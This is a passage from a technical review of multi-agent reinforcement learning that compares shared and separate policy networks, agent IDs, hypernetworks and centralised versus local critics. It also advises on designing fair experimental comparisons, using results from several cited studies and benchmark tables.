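Most games don't have this property, but a designer can give it to any of them by replacing each observation $\omega$ with the pair $(\omega, i)$, without changing the rules, the rewards or the information about the environment. One shared policy with agent IDs can therefore reproduce any set of separate policies, including an optimal set. Agents with different numbers of actions can also share a network if its output is as long as the largest action set and each agent ignores the entries it can't use.

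Terry and colleagues prove that, with IDs, an optimal shared policy exists. This is narrower than their description of the result as a proof that IDs allow convergence to optimal policies. It does not show that PPO, or any other algorithm, will find such a policy from a random starting point, or that a network of a given size can represent it.

The network usually receives the agent's ID as a list of zeros with a single one, so agent 3 in a six-agent game has the ID $(0,0,1,0,0,0)$. For image observations, Terry and colleagues compared four ways of marking the agent, such as adding an all-black or all-white channel, or an inverted copy of the image. After tuning the training settings on five games, they found two similar methods that worked consistently.

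An action mask, a list of the actions available to an agent, can make one shared network behave differently for different types of agent. In *Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024) let one network score the actions of every unit type in StarCraft, then mask out those that a unit lacks. Marines can then move and attack, while Medivacs can move and heal. The method does not distinguish two Marines with the same observation, which weakens one of the paper's theoretical claims. Yu, Lin and colleagues conclude that masks restore the full reward in a game with two groups of $N$ agents, where every agent within a group has to pick a different, prescribed action. But the members of a group still share one set of probabilities, so with $N = 2$ each group succeeds at most a quarter of the time unless something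 else distinguishes its members.

### Why IDs often fail in training

Tessera and colleagues tested IDs in two games with $n$ agents and $n$ actions. In the Specialisation Game, an agent earns $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of agents, itself included, that pick its action, so it earns 1 if nobody else picks it. In the Synchronisation Game, an agent earns $1/(n-k+1)$, which reaches 1 only when everyone picks the same action. Each episode lasts ten steps, and at each step all agents have the same observation, which is the whole group's previous actions.

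The agents learned with REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method that lacks PPO's clipping, for 10,000 training steps. The table gives the mean reward over ten training runs, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column gives the expected reward for choosing actions uniformly at random, calculated from the payoff rules. In the Specialisation Game it is $1 - (1 - 1/n)^n$.

| Game | Agents | Separate networks | Shared, no ID | Shared, with ID | Random choice |
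|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | 2 | 0.88 ± 0.09 | 0.50 ± 0.00 | 0.64 ± 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Specialisation | 4 | 0.74 ± 0.08 | 0.25 ± 0.00 | 0.40 ± 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Specialisation | 8 | 0.68 ± 0.02 | 0.12 ± 0.00 | 0.25 ± 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Specialisation | 16 | 0.64 ± 0.01 | 0.06 ± 0.00 | 0.13 ± 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Synchronisation | 2 | 0.83 ± 0.12 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.91 ± 0.09 | 0.75 |
| Synchronisation | 4 | 0.32 ± 0.03 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.67 ± 0.15 | 0.33 |
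| Synchronisation | 8 | 0.14 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.54 ± 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Synchronisation | 16 | 0.07 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.14 | 0.07 |

The shared network without IDs scored $1/n$ in the Specialisation Game and 1 in the Synchronisation Game, the scores agents earn when they all always choose the same action. Adding IDs raised the Specialisation score, but it stayed below random choice at every group size. IDs also lowered the Synchronisation score, where telling agents apart had no benefit.

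Separate networks clearly beat random choice at specialisation only with two agents, so Tessera and colleagues' conclusion that they excel at it looks too generous. With 16 agents, they scored the same as random choice in both games. Random choice does fairly well in a game that rewards spreading out, so in the larger groups the separate networks won mostly because they had learned so little. The table is much better evidence that a shared network with IDs can fail than that separate networks succeed.

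In the one-shot version of the games, however, where there are no earlier actions to observe, the shared network with IDs came close to the best possible score in the Specialisation Game and reached it in the Synchronisation Game, with up to 32 agents. So the network could use the IDs, but had trouble when it had to process them together with observations.

A small example shows how that can happen. Take a policy with two actions, A and B, and no hidden layer. Its preference for A over B is

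$$z_i = w \cdot o + v_i,$$

where the weights $w$ on the observation serve every agent and $v_i$ is the weight on agent $i$'s ID. Suppose that two agents have the same observation $o$, and that agent 1 should learn A and agent 2 should learn B. Agent 1's update pushes the weights $(w, v_1, v_2)$ in the direction $(o, 1, 0)$, while agent 2's pushes them in the direction $-(o, 0, 1)$. The cosine of the angle between these directions, which runs from 1 for full agreement to −1 for direct opposition, is

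$$-\frac{|o|^2}{|o|^2 + 1}.$$

The cosine is −1/2 if one observation input is active with value 1, and −8/9 if eight are. The two agents pull the observation weights in opposite directions, so only the ID weights retain the difference between them. If the network receives no observation, the cosine is 0 and neither agent interferes with the other.

Tessera and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured the cosine between agents' gradients, the directions in which their experience pushes the shared weights. The cosines were negative for the shared network with IDs and observations. When they trained a version with the ID as its only input, its gradients were nearly independent, and it did better in the Specialisation Game at every group size they tested, including the small groups in which the observation is short. Removing the observation is not a general remedy, since in other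 tasks agents need it. A miner, for example, has to see the map to find ore.

The interference is strongest when agents have similar observations but need different actions. If two miners see different parts of the map, the network can produce different actions from their observations as well as their IDs. In Coop Mining, the ID may therefore matter little while the agents are spread out, and more when several stand around one gold ore and some should leave.

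### Generating each agent's weights from its ID

HyperMARL, the method that Tessera and colleagues propose, keeps one set of trained weights but no longer feeds the ID and the observation into the same network. A second network, called a hypernetwork, takes the agent's ID, or a learned list of numbers standing for the agent, and outputs all the weights of that agent's policy:

$$\theta^i = h_\psi(e^i).$$

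Here $e^i$ represents agent $i$ and $\psi$ are the weights that training adjusts. The resulting policy, with weights $\theta^i$, receives only the observation. A similar hypernetwork produces the critics.

The chain rule shows what changes in training. The gradient with respect to $\psi$ is a sum over agents,

$$\nabla_\psi J = \sum_i \nabla_\psi h_\psi(e^i)\; Z_i,$$

where $Z_i$ is the ordinary policy gradient for agent $i$, averaged over that agent's own records. The other factor depends on the agent's identity and the current hypernetwork, and not on what happened in the episodes. The noise in each agent's experience is therefore averaged within that agent before it reaches the weights that everyone shares. In an ordinary shared network with IDs, every recorded step of every agent changes the same weights directly.

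How much the agents share depends on the hypernetwork. In the simplest one, each agent's weights are a row of a matrix plus a common vector. Without the common vector, the agents share no parameters, and the method is the same as training separate networks. A hypernetwork with hidden layers shares more, but does not guarantee that two agents end up with different weights.

The most relevant test for resource games is Dispersion, in which four agents should each collect a different piece of food. Tessera and colleagues trained with PPO for 20 million steps, using both local and centralised critics. Separate networks reached the optimal policy with either critic, and HyperMARL matched them. The ordinary shared network with IDs fell short with both critics, and neither longer training nor enlarging it to HyperMARL's parameter count fixed this. A centralised critic did not make up for using the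 ordinary shared network, at least in this game.

The ordinary shared network did better on other tasks. In Navigation, agents move to assigned goals and are rewarded continuously for getting closer. With two or four agents, the shared network performed about as well as separate networks, even when every agent had its own goal, and HyperMARL pulled ahead only with eight. Tessera and colleagues think the shared network did well because the rewards were frequent. On SMAX, a set of StarCraft-like battles where agents can succeed by behaving similarly, HyperMARL and ordinary sharing reached about the same win rates, though the shared network sometimes learned slightly faster at the start.

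When Tessera and colleagues fed the observation into the hypernetwork along with the agent ID, undoing the separation, returns fell in Dispersion and in a 17-agent robot task. This is the most direct evidence that the separation matters, rather than the extra network. In Navigation, the learned agent representations $e^i$ started at right angles to each other, a cosine distance of 1. After training, the distance was 0.88 when all agents had the same goal and 1.01 when their goals differed. The shift is in the expected direction but small.

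For a small team, HyperMARL needs more parameters than either separate networks or an ordinary shared network, although the number hardly grows as agents are added if the hypernetwork has hidden layers. It is also sensitive to its settings. On a 20-agent SMAX map, its win rate ranged from 8% to 45% depending on the learning rate, the size of the agent representation and the width of the hypernetwork. The ordinary shared network's win rate ranged from 11% to 42% over the same learning rates.

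### Separation by skill, neighbours and role

Outside such controlled games, shared networks have relied on inputs that carry more meaning than an ID. In *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), an early example with several resources, simulated agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for income. Some agents earn more per house than others. A single policy network, trained with PPO, controlled all the agents and took each agent's skill as one of its inputs. Agents with low building skill came to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled builders bought materials and built houses. The network produced both roles from differences in the agents' skill, position and possessions. Each agent also had an incentive to specialise, because its reward depended on its own income and effort.

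The shared network can respond in fewer ways when its inputs carry less information. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a 30 by 30 grid, where each played the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours at every step. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns $1 + D$ and the cooperator loses $D$. All the agents used one Q-network, which estimates the long-run payoff of each action.

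The network's input was five binary digits, which encoded the last moves of the agent and its four neighbours. With only 32 possible inputs, the 900 agents could follow at most 32 different sets of action probabilities at any moment. The input did not include how far training had progressed or how much the other agents were exploring, so four cooperating neighbours could be a stable group late in training or an accident early on.

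Weng and Lee controlled exploration with a temperature that fell during training, and summarised its level as $B$, the average temperature over the first half of training. With $D = 0.25$, average cooperation over 30 runs was fairly high up to about $B = 0.2$ and then declined as $B$ rose. Training stayed stable throughout, but the estimated values of cooperating and defecting moved closer together until the network hardly distinguished between them.

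When Weng and Lee added the current temperature and a measure of training progress to the five input digits, cooperation held steady or rose slightly as exploration increased. Adding just one of the two also helped, but only over part of the range.

They also split the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. For each level of exploration, they looked for the largest $D$ at which cooperation stayed above a cut-off. With one network, this value fell steadily as exploration grew, while with ten it fell at first and then partly recovered. Grouping therefore made cooperation less sensitive to strong exploration. But the grouped agents cooperated much less overall, so the cut-off was only 15% for them, compared with 55% for the single network.

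These results may not transfer to shared-parameter PPO, because Weng and Lee's network learned from stored experience that included moves made under outdated policies, whereas PPO discards its data after each update. A low rate of cooperation also need not mean that learning has gone wrong, because defecting gives an agent a higher reward in each round whatever its neighbour does. More generally, a shared network can't respond differently to two situations that give it identical inputs, whether they belong to two agents or to two stages of training.

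At the other extreme, language models can read whole paragraphs describing their role and task. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, giving each a title and a role description. Every agent runs on the same weights, and training gives every agent the same advantage, calculated from the organisation's total reward without a critic. The copies differ in their context, which contains the role description, the messages they have received and their own work so far. The executive can also give them different tools.

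Over 200 training steps, the division of work changed. In 15 environments where the organisation had to build software, "lead" roles rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. On EdgeBench, a set of long research and engineering problems kept out of training, they rose from about 2% to 8.2%. A lead engineer made twice as many tool calls that produced work as the other specialists, and spent 6.5% of its calls on co-ordination, compared with 31% for the others. The share of opening plans that split the building work by component fell from 71% to 36%, while the share with one main builder supported by testers and reviewers rose from 22% to 49%.

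This may be partly because a language model has already learned from human writing what a reviewer or a lead engineer does, so the role title alone points it towards suitable behaviour. A network trained from scratch and given only an ID has to discover by trial and error what agent 3 should do differently from agent 4.

Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that human writing may have shaped the roles and that the design imposed some of the structure. The executive's position was fixed in advance, and training penalised organisations that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed. The experiment is good evidence that context alone can produce lasting roles in agents with identical weights. It had no arm in which the specialists had separately trained weights, so it doesn't show whether separate weights would have produced better roles.

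## Choosing the critic: what a centralised value function adds

The choice of critic affects only training, whereas the choice between shared and separate weights determines whether agents can act differently on the same input. A better critic can make learning faster or more reliable, but the rewards still determine which behaviour is best.

### How MAPPO trains its critic

At step $t$, the critic takes an input $x_t$ and outputs a prediction $V(x_t)$. In the usual case where the agents share a common reward, $V(x_t)$ predicts the group's discounted future reward. After the agents have acted for a fixed number of steps, an update runs as follows.

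1. Compute the advantages $A_t$ from the critic's errors $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t)$, as in ordinary PPO.
2. Set a target for each prediction, $\hat R_t = A_t + V(x_t)$, which estimates the return that followed.
3. Adjust the critic's weights to reduce the squared difference between predictions and targets.
4. Put $A_t$ into PPO's clipped objective for each agent, and adjust the policy weights.
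5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few times on the same records, then collect new ones.

Many implementations also clip the critic's update, by minimising

$$\max\Big[\big(V(x_t)-\hat R_t\big)^2,\; \big(\mathrm{clip}(V(x_t),\,V_{\text{old}}-\epsilon,\,V_{\text{old}}+\epsilon)-\hat R_t\big)^2\Big].$$

If the old prediction was 3.0, the target is 4.0 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the loss stops falling once the prediction reaches 3.2.

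Yu and colleagues also found that rescaling the targets by a running mean and standard deviation often improved results and never made them worse. This rescaling was critical in Spread, a game of covering landmarks in which returns range from below −200 to 0. Reusing the same records too often was harmful, and on StarCraft 15 passes over each batch consistently led to worse policies, while 5 or 10 worked well.

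If the critic has one input for the whole group, every agent receives the same advantage. Suppose two miners in Coop Mining earn 16 from a gold ore while four other agents stand idle. With a common reward, the update makes both mining and standing idle more likely. The idle agents' undeserved credit adds noise, but it averages out over many episodes because the miners collect gold equally often when the idle agents do something else.

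### What the critic can take as input

Yu and colleagues compared four inputs on StarCraft:

| Critic's input | Content | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joint observations | All agents' observations joined together | Ineffective, especially with many agents |
| Environment state | General information supplied by the game | Better, but weak on harder maps |
| Agent-specific state | The environment state plus the agent's own observation | Strong |
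| Pruned agent-specific state | The same, without repeated features | Strong, and better still on several maps |

Joint observations grow with the number of agents. In Coop Mining, six agents with 11 by 11 views would give the critic 726 cells. Many of these would be repeated when agents stand close together, and the input would still leave out any part of the map that no agent can see. The environment state in StarCraft instead omits agent-specific details, such as the agent's ID and which actions it can take. Yu and colleagues advise including both global and agent-specific information while keeping the input short.

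### Why the critic leaves the goal unchanged

At the start of an update, before clipping takes effect, PPO moves agent $i$'s policy weights in the direction $A_t \nabla \log \pi_i(a^i_t \mid o^i_t)$. The advantage contains the term $-V(x_t)$, which is the same whichever action the agent picks. Averaged over the agent's actions, its contribution is proportional to

$$\sum_a \pi_i(a \mid o^i)\,V(x)\,\nabla \log \pi_i(a \mid o^i) = V(x)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi_i(a \mid o^i) = V(x)\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

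Researchers call such a term a baseline. It makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. This holds whether $x$ is the agent's own observation or the whole map, because the agent's action probabilities depend only on $o^i$.

For example, take an agent in the Clean Up orchard that can't see the river. Half the time the river is clean and the agent will collect 10 more apples, and half the time it is dirty and the agent will collect none. Picking the apple beside it adds 1 in either case, and the agent currently picks it half the time. A local critic gets the same input in both cases, so the best it can do is predict the average return, 5.5. The advantage of picking the apple is then $11 - 5.5 = 5.5$ when the river is clean and $1 - 5.5 = -4.5$ when it is dirty, which averages 0.5. A critic with the river in its input predicts 10.5 when it is clean and 0.5 when it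 is dirty, so the advantage is 0.5 every time. The average advantage is the same with both critics, but estimating it takes far fewer samples with the centralised one.

With individual rewards, neither critic gives this agent a reason to clean, because cleaning means collecting fewer apples, and a critic with the full map only estimates that loss more precisely. With a common reward, cleaning increases the agent's return under either critic. If MAPPO agents trained on the group's total clean more than independent agents trained on their own apples, the reward may explain the whole difference.

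Agents that share a policy network have the same action probabilities on the same input, whichever critic trained them. The critic can still affect the diversity of their behaviour indirectly, by influencing which of several good solutions they reach.

The other prediction in $\delta_t$, $\gamma V(x_{t+1})$, stands in for future rewards and depends on what the agent did, so it is not a baseline. If $\lambda = 1$ and the records cover whole episodes, these predictions cancel and the baseline is the only prediction left. With the common setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, they do not fully cancel, so errors in the critic can bias the policy's updates.

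*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) shows how serious such errors can be for a single agent. In a control problem with an exact solution, the best policy the agent could represent had a control cost only 10.4% higher than an ideal controller that observes everything. Learning ended up far from that policy because variation from the hidden part of the state appeared as false curvature in the critic's estimates, and the policy followed the error. In the deep-learning experiments, giving the agent memory did not help, but changing how far ahead it looked did. The result may not carry over to MAPPO, where the critic can receive the hidden information, but it shows that an inaccurate critic can keep an agent from a good policy even though the reward is unchanged.

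### Equal gradients in expectation

Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a centralised critic gives policies better directions to move in. Their local critic estimates $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, the team's expected return given agent $i$'s history of observations and actions, $h_i$, and its next action. Their centralised critic estimates $Q(\mathbf h, \mathbf a)$, which takes the histories and actions of all agents. If both are accurate, then

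$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(\mathbf h, \mathbf a) \mid h_i, a_i\,\big].$$

The local value is the centralised value averaged over everything the other agents might have observed and might do. The policy update multiplies either value by $\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, which depends only on agent $i$'s own history and action, so both critics give the same expected gradient. The averaging happens during critic training with a local critic and during the policy update with a centralised one.

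The Climb Game, which has two agents and no observations, shows what this means for cooperation. Both agents receive the payoff in the table.

| | Agent 1 plays A | Agent 1 plays B | Agent 1 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2 plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2 plays B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2 plays C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If agent 2 chooses at random, A earns agent 1 an average of $(11 - 30 + 0)/3 \approx -6.3$, and C earns $(0 + 6 + 5)/3 \approx 3.7$. A centralised critic assigns the correct value of 11 to both agents playing A. But agent 1 can't choose agent 2's action, so its update averages over agent 2's three actions and moves its policy away from A.

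Experiments support this. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2021), agents played the game 25 times per episode, so the best possible return was 275, or 11 per round. Shared-parameter PPO and MAPPO both scored 175 in every run, or 7 per round. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a single controller that chose both agents' actions together consistently reached 275.

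The equality assumes that the team has a common reward, that the critics are exactly right about the current policies, and that the experience comes from those policies. With individual rewards, the averaging argument still works if the centralised critic predicts the same agent's return as the local one. Lyu and colleagues call the assumption of accurate critics unrealistic. In practice, a local critic can become outdated as the other agents change, while a centralised critic has more inputs to learn from, so one may be much easier to train than the other.

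### The variance cost

Lyu and colleagues also prove that policy updates are at least as noisy with a centralised critic as with a local one. In the Climb Game, an accurate local critic always values agent 1's action A at −6.3. A centralised critic values it at 11, −30 or 0, depending on agent 2's action. The average is the same, but the standard deviation is 17 instead of 0.

This result and the Clean Up example, in which the centralised critic reduced noise, can both hold because the updates use the critic differently. Lyu and colleagues' comparison puts the value $Q$ directly into the update, so a centralised critic brings in the other agents' randomness. MAPPO uses recorded rewards, which contain that randomness under either critic, and subtracts $V$, so a centralised critic can remove noise that comes from hidden circumstances. The centralised critic's prediction for the next step can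 still add noise from the other agents, so the theorem does not settle whether MAPPO's updates are noisier than those of shared-parameter PPO.

### When the critic receives only the state

A critic that receives the true state and no histories can be wrong on average when agents observe only part of the environment. Amato illustrates this with Dec-Tiger, a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Agents can listen, which gives a noisy clue, or open a door. An agent that has heard the tiger on the left ten times is in a much better position than one that has heard nothing. But the game has only two states, tiger left and tiger right, so a state-only critic can assign only two values and can't reflect this difference. Listening therefore appears to gain nothing, and the agents learn to open a door without listening first.

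In Clean Up, the same problem would arise for an agent with memory that walks to the river, sees that it is dirty and returns to the orchard. When it returns, the map is the same as if the agent had never gone, so a state-only critic assigns no value to what the agent learned.

*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) traces the problem to the definition of the value. The value of a state is generally ill-defined for an agent with memory, since the agent may reach the same state with different histories. If the agent reacts only to its latest observation, the value is well-defined under mild assumptions but usually biased, and is unbiased only under stronger assumptions. Lyu and colleagues show that the bias can be arbitrarily large in general.

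A critic that receives both the histories and the state avoids the bias, because averaging its values over the possible states gives the correct value for the histories. Its updates are even noisier in theory, but Lyu and colleagues recommend it because it usually performs well. Yu and colleagues' agent-specific state follows the same principle but adds only the agent's observation to the state.

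In their experiments, Lyu and colleagues found no significant difference between types of critic on most tasks. Local critics did better in environments that favour stable policies. State-only critics did little harm on many popular benchmarks, where little is hidden from the agents. Amato puts StarCraft in this group, so good results there are weak evidence that a state-only critic is safe elsewhere.

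### How the StarCraft results changed

Early comparisons favoured the local critic. In 2020, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that their shared-parameter PPO, which used a local critic, outscored MAPPO results from a concurrent paper by wide margins on hard StarCraft maps. It also did substantially worse on some of these maps when they gave its critic the full state. They suggested that the larger input contained irrelevant information. By 2022, Yu and colleagues had obtained nearly equal results from local and centralised critics with better-chosen critic inputs.

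The table gives median win rates in per cent. The 2022 MAPPO column uses the pruned agent-specific state.

| Map | Local critic, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | Local critic, 2022 | MAPPO, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 80 | 0 | 98.4 | 100 |
| 6 Hydralisks v. 8 Zealots | 60 | 9 | 84.4 | 88.3 |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots v. 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | 90 | 80 | 82.8 | 84.4 |
| 27 v. 30 Marines | not in this comparison | not in this comparison | 69.5 | 93.8 |

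Two studies reported scores of 0 and 100 on Corridor for algorithms they both called MAPPO. That difference is larger than any gap between the two critics in the later study, from 2022. On most of that study's 23 maps, the critics scored within a few points of each other, often less than the variation between runs. The clear exception was the battle with 27 allied units, where the centralised critic added 24 points, or 16 without the pruning.

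### Where the centralised critic helped

Hanabi offers a cleaner test, because the critic receives information that matters and that the agent lacks. In this cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own. Yu and colleagues gave MAPPO's critic the agent's own cards as well. Their average scores, out of a possible 25, were:

| Players | Local critic | Centralised critic |
|---|---|---|
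| 2 | 24.00 ± 0.02 | 23.89 ± 0.02 |
| 3 | 23.25 ± 0.33 | 23.77 ± 0.20 |
| 4 | 22.52 ± 0.37 | 23.57 ± 0.13 |
| 5 | 20.75 ± 0.56 | 23.04 ± 0.10 |

The centralised critic made no useful difference with two players, but raised the score by 11% with five. Much of that gain came from more consistent results across runs, as the best five-player runs with and without the centralised critic were only 0.6 points apart. In Google Research Football, the agents' observations already describe the whole game, so the two methods are identical.

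Papoudakis and colleagues broadened the comparison to nine algorithms and 25 tasks, all with a common reward. They tuned each algorithm separately for each environment, used five runs per task and gave shared networks an agent ID. The tasks included matrix games, StarCraft, foraging and a warehouse where robots earn a reward only after delivering a shelf. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) reported that MAPPO was the best choice in the warehouse.

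Papadopoulos and colleagues then tested eleven algorithms on harder cooperative tasks. They left out PPO with a local critic, so their results can't show what the centralised critic adds, but they do show how much performance can vary between algorithms with the same type of critic. MAA2C, an older method, also uses a centralised critic and shared policies, but it lacks PPO's clipping and makes only one pass over each batch.

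| Task | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 5 agents, 20 by 20 grid | 0.78 ± 0.02 | 0.57 ± 0.18 |
| Warehouse, 4 agents, tiny map | 6.87 ± 7.12 | 17.1 ± 5.31 |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room | 286.80 ± 9.34 | 280.00 ± 0.00 |
| Overcooked, Asymmetric Advantages | 487.80 ± 107.60 | 0.30 ± 0.10 |
| Overcooked, Coordination Ring | 0.10 ± 0.10 | 0.07 ± 0.09 |

None of the eleven algorithms found an effective policy on Coordination Ring, the hardest kitchen. In the warehouse, MAPPO no longer had the lead it held in 2021. Papadopoulos and colleagues mostly used default settings, so some of these gaps may be due to tuning.

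### A test against a near-optimal solution

*The price of decentralization* (2026) compares the critics directly on systems small enough to solve almost exactly. Each of four agents maintains one deteriorating component and chooses whether to inspect it, repair it or do nothing. The system works as long as at least $k$ of the four components work. The agents have a common cost and share one network with agent IDs, and each sees only an estimate of its own component's condition.

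The table shows the expected cost of the best of ten training runs, so lower is better.

| Components needed | Near-optimal | PPO, local critic | MAPPO | Actor-critic, local | Actor-critic, centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 50.41 | 54.75 | 54.16 | 57.90 | 53.58 |
| 2 of 4 | 138.59 | 145.99 | 148.06 | 146.67 | 146.39 |
| 3 of 4 | 303.93 | 310.63 | 310.36 | 312.59 | 310.48 |
| 4 of 4 | 747.54 | 749.16 | 748.22 | 756.81 | 748.78 |

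With PPO, the centralised critic lowered the cost by 1.1% when one component was enough and raised it by 1.4% when two were needed. The other two differences were within measurement error. MAPPO also varied more between runs than its local counterpart in the one-component case. The last two columns are for older actor-critic methods, which learn from stored experience and have no clipping. For them, the centralised critic cut the cost by 7.5% in the one-component case, so its benefit depends on the algorithm it is used with.

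Spare components made coordination harder with either critic. The decentralised algorithms' average gap to the near-optimal cost rose from 0.3% when all four components were needed to 10.3% when one was enough. Another method, which gave every agent the whole group's information even when acting but had the agents choose their actions separately, still had a gap of 6.8% when one component was enough.

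The best solution in that case is for two agents to maintain their components and the other two to let theirs fail. With either critic, PPO learned to concentrate repairs on the two components that are cheapest to maintain. The costs, the agent IDs and the differences between components were enough to produce these roles without a centralised critic.

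## Running the comparison on equal terms

We can attribute a difference in return to weight sharing or the critic only if nothing else changed. The surest way to isolate these effects is to train every combination of the two choices on the same reward and keep the other conditions equal.

### Six arms under one reward

Experimenters call each version of a method an arm. Three ways of assigning weights and two kinds of critic make six arms:

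| Policy weights | Local critic | Centralised critic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | Independent PPO | Separate policies with centralised critics |
| One shared network, no ID | Shared-parameter PPO | MAPPO without IDs |
| One shared network with ID | Shared-parameter PPO with IDs | MAPPO with IDs |

Comparing the two columns within a row isolates the effect of the critic, and comparing rows within a column isolates the effect of sharing weights. The grid also shows whether one effect depends on the other. For example, a centralised critic might add 10 to the group's return when agents have separate networks but only 1 when they share. An experiment with just independent PPO and MAPPO would give a single difference in return, which can't show this dependence.

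When all agents receive the same reward, one centralised critic can serve the whole team. In the row with separate networks, however, this would both reduce the number of critics and widen their input. Giving each agent its own centralised critic widens the input without changing the number of critics.

All six arms must use the same reward. A study of both individual and common rewards needs to run the grid once with each, and should score both sets of runs by the group's return, whichever reward the agents trained on.

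Papoudakis and colleagues ran four of these arms with PPO, as did Tessera and colleagues. Both groups left out the two arms with shared networks and no IDs. *JaxMARL*, a fast library of environments and algorithms by Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, shares weights among agents of the same kind in both IPPO and MAPPO, so users have to add the separate networks themselves.

### What to match and what to tune

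Every policy should receive the same observation, apart from the agent ID. Either all the policies should have memory or none should, because memory can distinguish agents that share a network. The centralised critic should receive everything the local critic receives, plus information about the other agents, so that switching from the local critic to the centralised one only adds information.

The entropy bonus affects the methods differently. In the game where two agents must choose different actions, the best shared policy without agent IDs picks each action with equal probability, which is also the policy the bonus favours. Separate networks must become nearly deterministic to reach the top score, which the bonus discourages. The bonus should therefore be tuned separately for each method over the same range of values, rather than fixed at one value for all.

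Researchers can match the size of each network or the total size across the team. In the Specialisation and Synchronisation Games, Tessera and colleagues roughly matched the total: with 16 agents, the separate networks had 17,728 parameters altogether and the shared network had 17,488. These totals imply that each separate network had only 4 hidden units, compared with 64 in the shared one. This may partly explain why the separate networks scored no better than random choice in the largest group. Matching each network's size is fairer for questions about behaviour, since an agent acts with only one network.

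Equal tuning means giving each arm the same search, which may end at different settings. In Navigation with eight agents, Tessera and colleagues selected a clipping limit of 0.1 for separate networks and 0.2 for the shared one when all agents had the same goal, and the reverse when the goals all differed. *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (2023) lists similar differences for VDN, which learns the team's value as a sum of the agents' values. In foraging, the best learning rate was 0.0003 with sharing and 0.0001 without, but in the warehouse it was the same for both.

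*PLATO* (2026) is a model to follow because it used 50 trials of an automated search for every method. Doing the same for the six arms would take 300 training runs before the comparison itself begins. The final runs should use new seeds, because the best of 50 trials scores highest partly by luck.

### Seven times the data

Sharing weights also increases the amount of data each network learns from. With seven Clean Up agents, 256 copies of the game and 1,000 steps between updates, a shared network learns from 1,792,000 records per update, while each separate network learns from 256,000.

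If the seven agents' records were independent, the shared network's updates would be less noisy by a factor of $\sqrt 7 \approx 2.6$. The actual reduction in noise is smaller because all seven agents in a copy of Clean Up experience the same changes in the river.

Experimenters can equalise the data in several ways:

| What is equal | Shared network | Separate networks | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
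| Environment steps | 256 copies, 1,792,000 records | 256 copies, 256,000 records each | Sharing |
| Records per network, by adding copies | 256 copies, 1,792,000 records | 1,792 copies, 1,792,000 records each | Separate networks, which get seven times the environment steps |
| Records per network, by discarding data | 256 copies, 256,000 records kept | 256 copies, 256,000 records each | Separate networks, since sharing loses its extra data |

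If all the networks are the same size, equal environment steps also mean roughly equal compute for learning, since seven networks processing 256,000 records each do the same amount of arithmetic as one processing 1,792,000. Adding environment copies for the separate networks multiplies the compute for both simulation and learning by seven.

Comparing methods at equal environment steps suits a practical question, such as which method to use when experience is hard to collect. To study the effect of sharing weights, it is more suitable to discard six-sevenths of the shared network's records. If sharing still does better with the smaller data set, its advantage comes from something other than the amount of data.

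Papoudakis and colleagues compared agents with and without shared networks over the same number of environment steps. Sharing raised the average return in every environment except the matrix games. The difference was not clear when averaged over all nine algorithms, but the gains were large in some tasks with sparse rewards. The researchers attribute the gains to each network training on more trajectories, which is plausible, but their design can't separate this from other effects of sharing.

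In Dispersion, Tessera and colleagues ran 16 copies of the environment for 128 steps between updates, so the four agents produced 8,192 records for the shared network and 2,048 for each separate network. The separate networks still reached the optimum and the shared network with IDs did not, so a shortage of data can't explain the shared network's failure.

Training length also affects the comparison. Separate networks may learn more slowly than shared ones, and if so, stopping early favours sharing. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) cites evidence that the ranking of algorithms can change with the number of training episodes. Publishing the whole learning curve lets readers see whether each method's returns had levelled off.

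### Seeds and intervals

A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. Different seeds give different initial weights, sampled actions and ore positions, so the same method can end up with very different returns. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote".

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how unreliable results from a few training runs are. They trained five algorithms on 26 Atari games, with 100 runs each, then repeatedly drew small subsets to imitate studies with few runs. The median score across games varied so much between subsets that published rankings could be wrong, and estimating it precisely took 50 to 100 runs.

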